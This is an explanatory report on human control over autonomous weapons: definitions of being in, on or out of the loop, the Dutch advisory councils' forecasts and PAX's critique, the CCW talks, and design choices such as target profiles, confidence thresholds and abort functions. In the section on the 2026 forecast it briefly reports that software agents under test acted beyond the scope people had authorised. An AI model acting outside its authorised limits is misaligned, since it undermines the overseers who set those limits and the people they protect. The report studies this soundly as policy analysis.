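# Human control of autonomous weapons: who can still decide, stop or recall the machine

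## What does it mean for a human to be in the loop of a weapon?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. Weapons with some of this ability have existed since at least the Second World War, when Germany used a torpedo that ran for 400 metres, switched on microphones and then steered towards the sound of a ship's propeller. Current examples include guns that shoot down missiles approaching a ship and drones that search an area for radar stations. Since 2014 states have discussed such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. Much of that discussion concerns the people around the weapon and whether any of them can still stop it.

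The usual shorthand for human control is that a person is "in the loop", meaning that they have some part in the process of selecting a target and attacking it. The phrase does not specify which part, and people use it for very different ones.

### Which weapons are autonomous

A weapon's critical functions are selecting a target and attacking it. Navigation and refuelling don't count, so refuelling itself in mid-air doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon. The US Department of Defense defines autonomous weapons by the critical functions alone, and explicitly includes weapons with a supervisor who can override them. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and say that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) and Human Rights Watch share it. They also point out that the definition is broad, since missiles that home on radar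 signals, and even landmines, have met it for decades.

*Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) uses a narrower definition, under which a weapon is autonomous only if nobody can stop the attack after launch. The report comes from two bodies that advise the Dutch government, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the CAVV, which advises on international law. A Patriot air-defence battery that picks its own targets while an operator watches is therefore autonomous under the American definition but not under the Dutch one. The American definition is better for asking who can stop an autonomous weapon, because the Dutch one excludes any weapon whose attack someone can still stop after launch.

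The CCW's members have had the same trouble. *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter on the talks from Reaching Critical Will, lists the choice of critical functions among the most debated issues of a week in September 2025. The draft at the time listed "select and engage", and the controversy was over the word "identify". By December, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the working draft of the treaty's expert group, had all three verbs. The choice matters because each function on the list is one more that a person could perform, which would take the weapon outside the definition.

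According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed wording, which Lundgren and Wood quote, covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life as a result, without intervention by the person operating them. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair put on record that the states understood this to depend on the system's capability, whatever purpose its makers had in mind. A system is still covered if people set only a category of targets and the system determines which objects within it to attack. The case is different when staff pick out a particular enemy formation, because they have then determined the targets themselves. The wording is not binding so far. In November 2026 the treaty's members agreed to spend two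 years developing an instrument, but without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

### In, on and out of the loop

Most writers classify weapons by how much control a person has over each attack. With a human *in the loop*, a person must choose or approve each target. The Tomahawk cruise missile, for example, flies to a target that somebody picked, and operators can redirect the latest version in flight. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon selects and attacks targets while a person supervises and can intervene. The Goalkeeper, a gun on frigates that shoots at incoming missiles, works this way. With a human *out of the loop*, nobody can intervene after activation. The Israeli Harpy drone searches an area and attacks any radar installation that meets its programmed criteria.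 Its operators know the type of target, the area and how long the drone will fly, but not which radar it will hit.

These labels don't form a scale from full control to none. The AIV and CAVV class fire-and-forget missiles as "in the loop" because a human selected the target, although that person may be unable to stop the attack, since nobody can redirect the missile after launch. They also concede that a Goalkeeper engagement can be too short for the supervisor "on the loop" to prevent a wrong shot, though the supervisor can shut the system down afterwards to prevent another.

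The labels also depend on where one draws the loop. An essay in the magazine Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot finds an aircraft on radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the aircraft and computes the best course to hit it. The same missile, used in the same way, has a human in the loop if the loop includes the pilot's release, but not if it covers only the final homing.

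Some writers use more labels, which doesn't help much. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, adds labels for humans over, beside and after the loop. It also reserves "in the loop" for systems that need human input at every stage, which excludes fire-and-forget missiles. The card does include a useful warning that the degree of human involvement can change during an operation. The South Korean SGR-A1, a sentry robot on the border with the North, has a fully automatic mode and another in which humans keep full control over the use of force, so a label can describe only its current setting.

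The AIV and CAVV dealt with the ambiguity by naming two loops. The *narrow loop* consists of the steps by which a particular target is selected and attacked. The *wider loop* is the whole targeting process around those steps, in which people set objectives, choose a weapon, consider the danger to civilians and decide to deploy. NATO divides this process into six steps:

1. the desired end state and the commander's objectives;
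2. the development and ranking of possible targets;
3. an analysis of the available capabilities;
4. the commander's decision and the assignment of forces;
5. mission planning and execution;
6. assessment of the result.

On this account, a Harpy has no human in the narrow loop after launch and several in the wider one. The councils draw a consequence from this: with an autonomous weapon, the definitive decision to use force moves from the moment before the shot to the earlier moment when someone deploys and activates the weapon. (They think a weapon with no human even in the wider loop unlikely within the next few decades: it would need significant advances in artificial intelligence, and they doubt that a state would want one.)

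The British card extends human control further, to political decisions, research, development and testing. By that standard, every weapon ever built has a human in the loop, including the landmine. Understanding control over an attack requires asking what each person could do and when.

### From design to strike

International humanitarian law, which governs how parties may fight an armed conflict, allows attackers to aim only at military targets, not civilians or civilian objects (distinction). They may not attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage (proportionality). They must take precautions throughout: verify the target, choose means and timing that keep civilian harm low, and warn civilians where possible. They must also call off the attack if the target proves unlawful or the harm excessive, which is hard if nobody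 can communicate with the weapon.

Take an imaginary loitering munition, a small drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives on it. This one looks for armoured vehicles by their heat and shape.

**Design.** Engineers and programmers choose the sensors and set the target profile, the sensor pattern that the munition treats as an armoured vehicle. They decide whether the munition has a radio link, and whether an operator can use that link to see a picture, approve a target or abort an attack. They may make these choices years before any attack, without knowing where the munition will fly.

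**Approval.** Officials and lawyers then examine the munition. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon is lawful, and in the Netherlands a committee of military personnel and defence officials advises the minister. The minister can refuse this type of weapon but has no particular strike to judge yet.

**Mission planning.** The commander and staff now set an objective in a real place, consider the possible targets and pick a weapon. If they pick the munition, they set its target profile, where it may operate and for how many minutes. The British organisation Article 36, named after the treaty provision, argues that human control over the consequences shrinks as a weapon operates for longer, over a wider area, with broader target parameters, or among more people and objects that could match them. A commander can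 therefore tighten control considerably without changing the software, for instance by cutting the flight from an hour to ten minutes.

An operator activates the munition by launching it on the commander's authority. Until then, anyone with that authority can keep it on the ground. If the munition has no communications link, the launch is also the last moment when a person can weigh distinction, proportionality and precaution.

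During the search, the munition circles while its software compares sensor readings with the target profile. The commander knows what kind of object it may attack and within which limits, but not whether it will find a vehicle or which one. Meanwhile, the situation on the ground changes. In an example from Article 36, a weapon that looks for vehicles by their infrared emissions and shape might attack a school bus in a populated area.

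When a munition detects something that matches its target profile, what happens next depends on the communication link its designers built and the commander's orders for using it. If the munition waits for an operator to approve the target, a human is in the loop. If it attacks unless a supervising operator aborts, the human is on the loop. If there is no link, the human is out of the loop. The same airframe could offer all three settings, with the same warhead and target profile. Staff assess the damage afterwards, which may improve the next mission but cannot change this strike.

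### When control is meaningful

Meaningful human control is the disputed standard that human control over an attack must be informed and effective, not merely formal. The Advisory Council on International Affairs and its partner committee give an example of formal control: an operator who presses a button when it lights up and receives no other information. They ask for three things. People must make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the surroundings to keep the attack lawful. The weapon must be well designed and realistically tested, and the people who use it must be trained. The two bodies also cite the philosopher Peter Asaro, who adds that people need enough time to think.

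The dispute is over how close to the strike this control has to come. The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that campaigns for a ban, demands that a commander have full awareness of the target area, be able to react to changes since the attack was planned, and be able to suspend or abort it quickly. The Dutch councils reply that nobody has had perfect, real-time knowledge of the target since the invention of the catapult, and that the ability to abort came only with modern weapons. Article 36 wants human control over individual attacks, while the councils would judge the targeting process as a whole.

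The catapult comparison is a fair answer to a demand for perfect knowledge, but a weaker one when the weapon is a munition that searches for an hour. A catapult crew chose where the stone would go, and it landed moments later. The commander of the loitering munition chose a category of target and an area, and the commander's information about that area becomes more outdated with every minute of flight. Much therefore depends on whether the commander could foresee how the weapon would behave. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes adequate predictability and reliability as essential to making human control meaningful.

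Three questions help to assess a person's place in the loop. Did the person know enough about this attack? Could they change it? Did they have time to? This test is original to this report and has no legal standing, but its parts come from the positions above. The question about information comes from the Dutch councils, the one about the power to abort from ICRAC, and the one about time from Asaro.

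"This attack" here means one strike on one target at one place and time. In legal assessments of proportionality, however, a series of directly related attacks counts as a single attack, so a commander may lawfully have weighed a whole mission at once without knowing anything about the vehicle that the munition hit.

A person can fail any one of the questions while passing the others. The operator with the lit button can withhold approval, and may have plenty of time to do so, but doesn't know what the target is. A Harpy's crew might learn many minutes before the strike that the radar below is a civilian one, but have no way to call the drone back. The Goalkeeper's supervisor knows what the gun is for and has a switch, but may not have time to use it. The designer of a target profile had months and could change nearly everything, but never knew of the attack. The profile affects every strike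 made with it, so the designer has a great deal of influence, but not control over a particular strike.

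## Is a weapon wholly independent of humans unlikely?

In 2015 the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV, the Dutch advisers who distinguished the narrow loop from the wider one, thought a weapon with no human in either loop was unlikely in the next few decades. They are probably right, but a person can take part in the wider loop without determining what the weapon hits.

### The argument of 2015

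The councils' argument has five premises:

1. An autonomous weapon makes no decisions. It follows rules that humans defined, in response to signals from its sensors.
2. Humans fix the type of target, the area and the length of the mission.
3. A human decides to deploy the weapon.
4. Humans would be "beyond the wider loop" only if a weapon carried out the whole targeting process by itself, from setting the military objective to choosing the time and place of its own use.
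5. Such a weapon is unlikely within the next few decades, and it is hard to see why a state would want one.

The first three describe existing weapons, and the fifth is a forecast. The councils based it partly on the weapons of 2015. Nearly all armed systems then kept a human in or on the loop, apart from the Harpy and a few others, and they did narrow jobs in simple surroundings. The councils also thought that computers were much worse than people at reasoning about context, and that a weapon able to choose targets nobody had programmed would need advanced artificial intelligence and an ability to learn. They reported an average estimate of several decades until machines reach human-level intelligence.

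They were less sure of their forecast for the "next few decades" than the phrase suggests. Their report concentrates on the ten years after 2015 and advises particular caution beyond that. They also called predictions about the future tasks of autonomous weapons "purely speculative".

In 2013 Christof Heyns, then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium on testing, producing and using lethal autonomous robots. The councils advised against one because they expected people in the wider loop to have enough opportunity to apply the law for at least the next decade. They also thought a moratorium would be impractical, because much of the software has civilian uses and nobody agreed on what the moratorium would cover. As far as they knew, only five states supported a moratorium or ban: Cuba, Ecuador, Egypt, the Holy See and Pakistan. They advised the government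 to revisit the question in five years.

Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), two lawyers at the US Naval War College, had already made a similar argument in *Out of the Loop* against Human Rights Watch, which wanted a ban. They wrote that even a fully autonomous system is "never entirely human-free", since somebody has to program it and somebody has to decide to use it in a particular place. They concluded that humans are never really out of the loop, "absent dramatic improvements in artificial intelligence".

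Their account of how human judgment gets into the machine is more detailed than the Dutch one. A programmer first decides, for example, how much expected civilian harm should stop an attack, and turns that judgment into a number the software can compare with its sensor readings. The commander then decides whether the weapon, with those numbers, is fit for the place where it will operate. In most cases nobody can change the numbers after launch, or after the weapon moves out of contact.

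Schmitt and Thurnher also wrote that no country was contemplating a weapon that would hunt people or objects without limits on area or type of target, and predicted that humans would set both limits for the foreseeable future. They dismissed the idea of robots that "go rogue" as a Hollywood invention, citing an interview with Alan Schultz of the US Naval Research Laboratory. The interview is weak support for such a confident claim, though the belief was fairly common in 2013.

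### A decision before the attack or a decision about the target

The weaker conclusion one can draw from this argument is that some human decision always precedes an attack. The stronger one is that a human decision determines what the weapon strikes.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough for the weaker conclusion. If people wrote the rules and a person deployed the weapon, human decisions preceded its actions. But the same is true of a landmine. It would also be true of the hypothetical weapon in premise 4, because the councils describe it as "programmed" to carry out the targeting process, and someone would have to program it. Every conceivable weapon meets this condition, so it can't separate acceptable weapons from unacceptable ones.

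The stronger conclusion depends on premise 2 and is better supported for some missions than for others. Suppose the commander sends the imaginary munition, which looks for armoured vehicles by their heat and shape, to search one valley for thirty minutes. If the valley holds one tank column and nothing else that is warm and roughly tank-shaped, the commander has in effect chosen the target. Schmitt and Thurnher use a similar case, a tank formation in a remote desert, to argue that even a weapon that can't tell soldiers from civilians has lawful uses.

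Now suppose the valley holds four tanks and two bulldozers. The commander's limits define a group of possible targets, and the software picks from it. The commander had enemy armour in mind, but the group consists of whatever the sensors register as armour, which may include the bulldozers. It can also change during the flight if another vehicle drives into the valley. So premise 2 supports the stronger conclusion when the group is small, the sensors classify the vehicles correctly and nothing relevant changes after launch. Otherwise, it supports only the claim that a human decided what kinds of thing the weapon might strike.

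Both pairs of authors come close to conceding this. The councils write that deploying an autonomous weapon involves no decision to attack a specific target, and that this decision is "implicit" in the decisions to deploy and activate. That is a generous use of the word. Somebody who authorises attacks on any radar in an area has accepted the risk of hitting a radar that they know nothing about, which isn't the same as deciding to hit it. Schmitt and Thurnher accept that a human may not be in control of a particular engagement, and argue that a human is responsible for it all the same. (Responsibility without control is a legal question, and a later section takes it up.)

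They also accept that control weakens with time. A programmer may set the weapon's limits using a pattern-of-life analysis, a study of when people normally move around an area. People change their habits, so the weapon may attack on the basis of an outdated study.

Premises 4 and 5 don't support the stronger conclusion. They are predictions that nobody will soon build a weapon that removes people from planning attacks. Those predictions could be correct even if the number of weapons that pick their own targets from a large group rises every year.

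### Why a state might want more independence

The claim that no state would want a wholly independent weapon is plausible if independence means that the weapon chooses its own objectives. States fight for their own purposes, and such a weapon would be of little use to them, or even dangerous.

Schmitt and Thurnher expected military pressure to make the United States stop keeping a human in the loop for lethal decisions, and they gave three reasons. Remote control takes a lot of people (one estimate was at least 55 for a single Predator drone). An enemy can jam or hack the link between operator and weapon. And people may be too slow, so that a force that waits for them loses the initiative to one that doesn't.

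These are mainly reasons to take people out of the narrow loop. But a weapon that can't rely on its radio link, or can't wait for a person, also has to determine for itself when and where to attack. Schmitt and Thurnher describe an unmanned vessel that the US research agency DARPA was designing to find, track and attack submarines during up to 90 days at sea. The design required human approval before an attack, at least initially. Without that requirement, people ashore might set the objective and the patrol area three months before an attack, and the vessel would determine everything else.

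Under Premise 4, humans would still be in the wider loop of such a vessel, since they set its objective and sent it out. The premise therefore groups together the choices of objective, time and place, which states can delegate separately. States have good reasons to let a weapon choose the time and place within broad limits, even if they never let it choose the objective. The forecast concerns only weapons that would choose all three, for which the military case is weakest.

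The councils compared the danger of speed to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to take almost 10% off the Dow Jones index within minutes. Autonomous weapons on opposing sides could react to one another in a similar way and start a "flash war" before political leaders had caught up. The councils concluded that humans must stay in the wider loop for crucial decisions, especially those that could escalate a conflict. This is sensible advice, but it doesn't show that states will follow it when they are in a hurry.

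### The councils' own exceptions

The councils did not rule out that humans could partly or almost completely lose control in the long term. They named three ways this could happen, each affecting a different part of their argument.

A weapon might learn from experience and change its rules of conduct. Premise 1 would then be false, because the weapon would no longer be following rules that humans had defined. The councils say that meaningful human control ends if people cannot predict what the weapon will do.

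This exception shows that they use "fully autonomous" inconsistently. In some passages, a weapon is fully autonomous if it carries out the entire targeting process, including choosing the objective. In others, it only has to make or learn its own rules and select and attack targets without human involvement. A learning weapon that a commander sends into a chosen valley for thirty minutes would be fully autonomous by the second definition but not by the first. The forecast is much more likely to be right under the first definition, but the second is more useful because human limits on a mission do little to control the weapon if nobody can predict how it will behave within them.

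Growing complexity can also make a weapon unpredictable, even if the weapon doesn't learn. Humans could write every rule it follows and still fail to foresee what the rules do in combination. The councils note that linking more systems together raises the risk of failure and makes it impossible to verify by calculation that they will behave foreseeably. Premises 1 to 3 would all remain true of such a weapon, but humans would lack the knowledge to make an informed decision to deploy it.

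Finally, armed forces might hand command functions to computers, which could then activate autonomous weapons by accident. This is the only exception that removes premise 3, the human decision to deploy, and it needs the least new technology in the weapon. Such a command system could mistakenly launch a Harpy, a weapon already in service in 2015, without any person deciding to deploy it. Somebody would still have installed the command system, so the weaker conclusion would hold even here, which again suggests that this conclusion isn't worth much.

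None of these routes requires a state to want a fully autonomous weapon. The forecast is about weapons designed to work without people, but in the exceptions control disappears as a side effect of other choices. The councils cite the scholars Armin Krishnan, Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, who expected human involvement in selecting and attacking targets to erode gradually. If they are right, a state could lose most of its control without deciding to give it up.

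The councils suggested a fail-safe, a mechanism that switches a weapon off if it malfunctions. This would help with some failures, but an engineer has to define a malfunction in advance, and the troubling cases are those nobody foresaw.

### PAX and the loophole

The Dutch peace organisation PAX, a founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published a response within weeks. PAX (2015) welcomed the councils' interest in meaningful human control but rejected most of how they used the concept. Its section on definitions is subtitled "the loop as loophole".

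PAX mainly objects that the wider loop puts human control too early. If people only set limits and decide to deploy the weapon, it argues, nobody has meaningful control over the selection and attack of targets, which are the functions that matter. PAX supports this with the councils' own statement that humans would have to make the judgments on distinction, proportionality and precaution for at least the next ten years. In PAX's view, those judgments require human control over selection and attack.

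PAX also complained that the councils had defined the problem away. The councils held that the autonomous weapons of 2015 were under meaningful human control and that only weapons with very advanced artificial intelligence would escape it, and they doubted that anyone would build those. They had mostly defined "autonomous" so narrowly that few weapons could qualify, which could lead a reader to think there was no problem at all.

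This is a good objection to inferring that a human controls a weapon because a human decided to deploy it, but the forecast could still be true. PAX attacked the forecast separately, citing an open letter in which some 3,000 researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics warned that autonomous weapons were feasible within years, not decades. However, the researchers were writing about offensive weapons beyond meaningful human control, while the councils' forecast was about weapons that run the whole targeting process. A drone that hunts vehicles by itself could fulfil the researchers' prediction without disproving the councils' forecast. The two sides were partly arguing about different weapons, in large part because of the councils' terminology.

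PAX also thought that the councils trusted states too much and relied too heavily on national weapon reviews. Few states carry out these reviews, and cluster munitions had passed them before states restricted those weapons by treaty. PAX asked what would happen if many countries had autonomous weapons and used them against the Netherlands, and it considered a review after five years far too passive. It also objected on ethical grounds that even a machine that obeyed the laws of war perfectly should not decide who dies.

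The Dutch foreign and defence ministers, Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert (2016), set out the government's view in a letter to parliament in March 2016, *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie*. They were responding to the councils, but they also took a side on PAX's main point. They accepted the councils' definition of an autonomous weapon and the idea that people exercise control through the wider loop, and they saw no need for new rules on meaningful human control. They reasoned that people choose the target category and the weapon, estimate the damage beforehand and assess the effects afterwards. All of this is true, but PAX hadn't denied it. PAX had objected that none of these people controls the selection of the particular target.

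Ministers Koenders and Hennis-Plasschaert went further than the councils by rejecting the development and use of fully autonomous weapons in advance, because such weapons could not meet the requirements of international law. They also warned that the Dutch armed forces should expect opponents, including non-state groups, to use autonomous weapons against them. This partly addresses PAX's worry about being attacked with such weapons, though the ministers' answer was adequate defence.

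### From forecast to ban

In June 2020 the government asked the Advisory Council on International Affairs and the CAVV for an update, and they changed their advice. In the 2021 version (English text dated April 2022), they called on the Netherlands to pursue an explicit ban on developing and using fully autonomous weapons, through a new protocol to the CCW. They described this as the most important difference from 2015.

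In 2015, "semi-autonomous" meant a weapon with a human in the loop. The update also changed the categories, leaving only two. Semi-autonomous weapons now include any with a certain degree of human control, and fully autonomous weapons have none.

This leaves the Harpy's classification unclear. It selects and attacks a particular radar without human involvement, which matches the update's short definition of a fully autonomous weapon. But a person sends it out, and if that counts as human control, it is semi-autonomous. In another passage the councils describe fully autonomous weapons as systems that learn their own rules and attack without human involvement or without the possibility of human intervention, "and thus without meaningful human control". The Harpy doesn't learn its own rules, so this description, read literally, doesn't cover it.

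The word "thus" is still surprising, because in 2015 the councils held that the wider loop could supply meaningful control even over a weapon that nobody could stop. The wording could mean that the impossibility of intervention is now enough to rule out meaningful control, which would take the councils most of the way to PAX's position. It could also mean that this matters only for weapons that learn their own rules, which would be a much smaller change.

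Their legal reason for the ban is that fully autonomous weapons cannot themselves apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution, so existing law already forbids their use and a ban would make this explicit. This reason is incomplete, because a weapon's inability to apply the rules matters only if no person applies them instead. A rifle can't apply them either, and in 2015 the councils said that no weapon was likely to be able to do so in the next ten years, or even the next few decades. They concluded then that the people who deploy a weapon must apply the law on its behalf. The scope of the ban therefore depends on whether a commander who approves a category of target an hour before the strike counts as applying the rules, which is the old dispute between the narrow loop and the wider one.

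The councils considered the issue more urgent than they had in 2015, although the law had changed little. They reported that investment had grown significantly, that the United States, China, Russia, Israel, Turkey and South Korea were all working on autonomous weapons, and that military use of semi-autonomous weapons was increasing rapidly. They also thought that worsening relations between the major powers had made international agreement less likely. Banning a weapon that no state wants would achieve little, so their call for a ban suggests that they had become less confident about what states want, although they may have wanted the ban only as a precaution.

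The update does, however, recommend that the Netherlands invest in semi-autonomous weapons and regulate them, partly because some threats, such as hypersonic missiles, leave people too little time to react.

### The forecast in 2026

In 2015, the councils expected autonomous weapons to remain under meaningful human control for at least ten years, a period that ended in October 2025. Whether they were right depends almost entirely on the standard for such control. The councils' standard at the time was met if informed people planned the weapon's mission and deployed it, so only an extraordinary case would fail. The forecast was already wrong in 2015 by PAX's standard, because the Harpy was in service.

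The forecast for "the next few decades" runs until at least 2035, so nothing built by 2026 can confirm it. A weapon would refute it only by setting its own military objective and choosing when and where to pursue it. A drone that finds and destroys vehicles without human approval doesn't do that, however good its recognition software, because somebody sent it to that area to attack vehicles. The CCW expert group's definition of September 2026 doesn't require that much independence either, since people may still set the category of targets. States are evidently worried about weapons far less independent than those in the forecast. Somebody could still be building a more independent weapon, and armed forces would have every reason to keep it secret.

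Evidence from outside the military is more relevant to the councils' exceptions than to the forecast. In several cases in 2026, software agents under test, which are programs that carry out tasks by themselves, acted outside the scope that people had authorised. These cases show that setting a limit for a system doesn't ensure that the system keeps to it, which is a problem for premise 2 and for Schmitt and Thurnher's confidence that machines won't go rogue. They don't show that an existing weapon would do the same. A munition with a fixed target profile has far fewer ways to depart from its instructions than an agent that works out its own steps towards a goal, so the cases matter most for future weapons that run on that kind of software.

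## What do designers and programmers settle before a weapon is used?

A munition with a fixed target profile attacks only what matches the profile. A commander may choose among several profiles, but designers built all of them. Designers also decide how close a match has to be, what the operator sees and whether anyone can call off the attack.

### Profiles made of rules

The simplest profiles are lists of measurements. In a weapon that homes on radar, such as the Harpy, the receiver picks up a signal and measures, for example, its frequency, the length of each pulse and the interval between pulses. The software compares these values with a stored library, in which each entry describes one type of radar as a set of ranges. A hypothetical entry might specify a frequency of 2.9 to 3.1 gigahertz, pulses of 5 to 7 microseconds and one pulse every 2.0 to 2.2 milliseconds. If all three measurements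 fall inside the ranges, the weapon attacks the source of the signal. Otherwise it keeps searching.

Someone has to decide whether a type of radar belongs in the weapon's target library and how wide a range of signals its entry should cover. A narrow range excludes an enemy radar whose crew has changed its settings, but a wide one may include civilian radars that track aircraft or weather, since some use neighbouring frequencies. The method's advantage is that another engineer can read the entry and dispute it.

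The choice of sensor also rules out some targets. According to a Hoover Institution essay, the Harpy's sensors cannot target people directly. No commander can override that limit, although anyone standing next to a radar the weapon attacks is still in danger.

A profile of this kind describes an object's signal or appearance but not how the object is being used. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) distinguishes objects that are military by nature, such as warships and military radars, from civilian objects that become military objectives only through their use or purpose. A farmer's lorry may become a lawful target while it carries ammunition, but its heat and shape hardly change. The ICRC considers it difficult, if not impossible, to ensure that an autonomous weapon hits only military objectives unless its targets are military by nature. A sharper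 sensor wouldn't solve this, because it still wouldn't measure how the lorry is being used.

### Profiles learned from pictures

The imaginary munition from the earlier sections has a harder task than the radar weapon because it must identify an armoured vehicle by heat and shape, from any angle and perhaps through smoke. Nobody can write a short list of ranges for that, so its designers would probably train an image classifier, software that learns from examples to sort images into categories.

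Designers and programmers start by collecting thousands of heat images of armoured vehicles and of other things the munition may fly over, such as lorries, tractors, buses and bulldozers. The images they leave out also affect what the classifier learns. If every tank in the collection stands in a desert and every bus in a city, the classifier may learn to distinguish sand from tarmac instead of tanks from buses.

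People then label each image "armoured vehicle" or "other". Labelling involves some of the hardest questions. An armoured ambulance has the shape of an armoured vehicle, but the law protects it. A burnt-out tank is no longer worth attacking, and a tank crew may be climbing out to surrender. If the labelling instructions don't cover such cases, each labeller has to improvise.

During training, a program adjusts what may be millions of numbers inside the classifier until the classifier's outputs match most of the labels. Nobody writes the resulting rule, and usually nobody can work it out from the numbers afterwards. The trained classifier gives each new image a score between 0 and 1. The designers set a confidence threshold, and the munition treats anything that scores above it as a target.

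### Where to put the threshold

Suppose the designers try the classifier on 1,000 images of armoured vehicles and 1,000 of civilian vehicles, none of which they used in training. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Threshold | Armoured vehicles missed | Civilian vehicles treated as targets |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 40 | 90 |
| 0.90 | 180 | 15 |
| 0.99 | 450 | 2 |

Some bulldozers score higher than some tanks, so no threshold can eliminate both missed targets and wrongful attacks. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. Better images or a better sensor could reduce both.

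Which row is best depends on how bad a wrongful attack is compared with a missed target. Assume for a moment that the score is an accurate probability *p* that the object is an armoured vehicle. Let *W* be the harm of attacking the wrong object and *M* the cost of letting a real target go. Attacking is better on balance only if *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which means:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *M*)

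If a wrongful attack is nine times as bad as a missed target, the confidence threshold for attacking should be 0.9, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold should be 0.99. An engineer who enters 0.9 has therefore judged a wrongful attack to be nine times as bad as a missed target, perhaps without noticing.

The calculation overstates the classifier's reliability, because the classifier's scores are often not accurate probabilities. Objects that score 0.95 may turn out to be tanks much less than 95% of the time, especially in surroundings unlike those in the training images. The law doesn't supply a ratio either, even though the munition needs a number. According to the ICRC, the legal definitions of a combatant and a military objective are hard to reduce entirely to a formula.

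No single threshold suits every mission, because the number of wrongful attacks also depends on how many civilian vehicles are in the area, which the designers don't know. They could let the commander adjust the threshold, but the commander would then need something like the table above to choose a sensible value.

### What testing can show

According to the ICRC, a weapon's performance depends on whether the target profile fits the legal definition of a military objective, how accurately the sensor detects the relevant information, how reliably the software and other components turn that information into a strike, and how accurately the strike lands. Engineers can measure the last three on a test range, but testing can't settle the first, which is a matter of judgment.

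A test range also has no real enemy. In war, opponents hack systems and feed false signals to sensors, and weapons interact with other systems in ways nobody planned. The ICRC therefore considers autonomous weapons inherently less reliable in armed conflict than in peacetime. In Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco writes that no testing regime can predict every outcome, particularly against an adversary that adapts. If enemy crews learn that the munition ignores buses, they have a reason to change the outline of their tanks. The error rates from the range are best read as the weapon's performance when nobody is trying to fool it.

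### Limits, screens and abort functions

*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) proposes three practical kinds of human control: control over the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target; control over the environment in which it operates; and interaction with it during use. All three depend partly on design. A commander can confine a munition to one side of a river only if its software accepts a boundary and its navigation is accurate enough to keep to it. A ten-minute limit requires a timer and a safe action for the munition to take when time runs out, such as disarming itself.

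Designers can also program responses to particular situations. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish mention disablement and abort criteria, which are conditions under which a system shuts down or breaks off without anyone instructing it to at the time. For instance, the munition might disarm itself when it loses satellite navigation.

Designers and programmers also decide what a weapon does when a person doesn't answer. Trabucco's earlier essay for the Modern War Institute, *What Is Meaningful Human Control Anyway*, begins with an imaginary Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle and asks its operators for permission to strike. The vehicle will reach a residential area in fifteen seconds. The operator is still deliberating when the drone attacks, with one second left in the period it has calculated is best for a strike,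 and six noncombatants die. A planner had authorised strikes in remote areas, but the drone could attack only because its software also allowed a strike without an answer. If the software had required approval, the operator's hesitation would have prevented the attack.

The operator's screen needs the same scrutiny. Trabucco points out that an operator may respond differently to "95 percent enemy" than to "5 percent not enemy", although the two are equivalent. A designer might also show only a box around the vehicle labelled "target", which wouldn't tell the operator that the score was barely above the threshold.

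A confusing display was one reason the American warship USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, writes that the ship's weapon control interface was overly complex and gave the controllers the false impression that the airliner was descending towards them. She also blames the crew's excessive trust in the system.

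The US Department of Defense requires the interface of an autonomous weapon to be readily understandable to trained operators, give traceable feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for activating and deactivating functions. Puscas warns against treating "readily understandable" as a demand for simplicity. Many specialists she cites think that a simple screen on a complex weapon hides the complexity without reducing it.

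An abort function needs a receiver on the munition, a secure link, software that breaks off the dive and somewhere harmless for the warhead to go. Designers may leave this function out to save weight or money, or because an enemy could jam or hijack the link. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes a recommendation from the British defence scientists Michael Boardman and Fiona Butcher that designers build in modes that allow human intervention and require human input at specific steps of targeting. Commanders cannot make up for the lack of these features by giving orders on the day of the attack.

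Software updates can reopen nearly all these choices after the weapon has entered service. An update can add a radar to the library, replace the classifier, move the threshold or rearrange the screen, while the munition looks exactly as it did before. Retraining a classifier on pictures of a new tank can also make it worse at telling older tanks from bulldozers, so the results of earlier tests may no longer hold. (Who can push or withhold an update during a war is a question about suppliers, which a later section covers.)

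### The weapon review

Reviewers under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I ask whether using a new weapon would break the law in some or all circumstances, so they can find the same weapon lawful in an empty desert and unlawful in a town. According to the ICRC, they must also ask whether people could direct the weapon at a specific military objective and limit its effects in all normal or expected circumstances.

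Reviewers of the munition could examine the labelling instructions, the origin of the images, the error rates at each threshold, the operator's screen and what happens when the link fails. Trabucco argues in Just Security that a state can't do the review without examining such choices, and that lawyers should take part from the beginning. Otherwise, engineers settle legal questions by default. She is right about the timing, because if lawyers object to how armoured ambulances were labelled only once the munition is finished, the designers have to relabel the images, retrain the classifier and repeat the tests.

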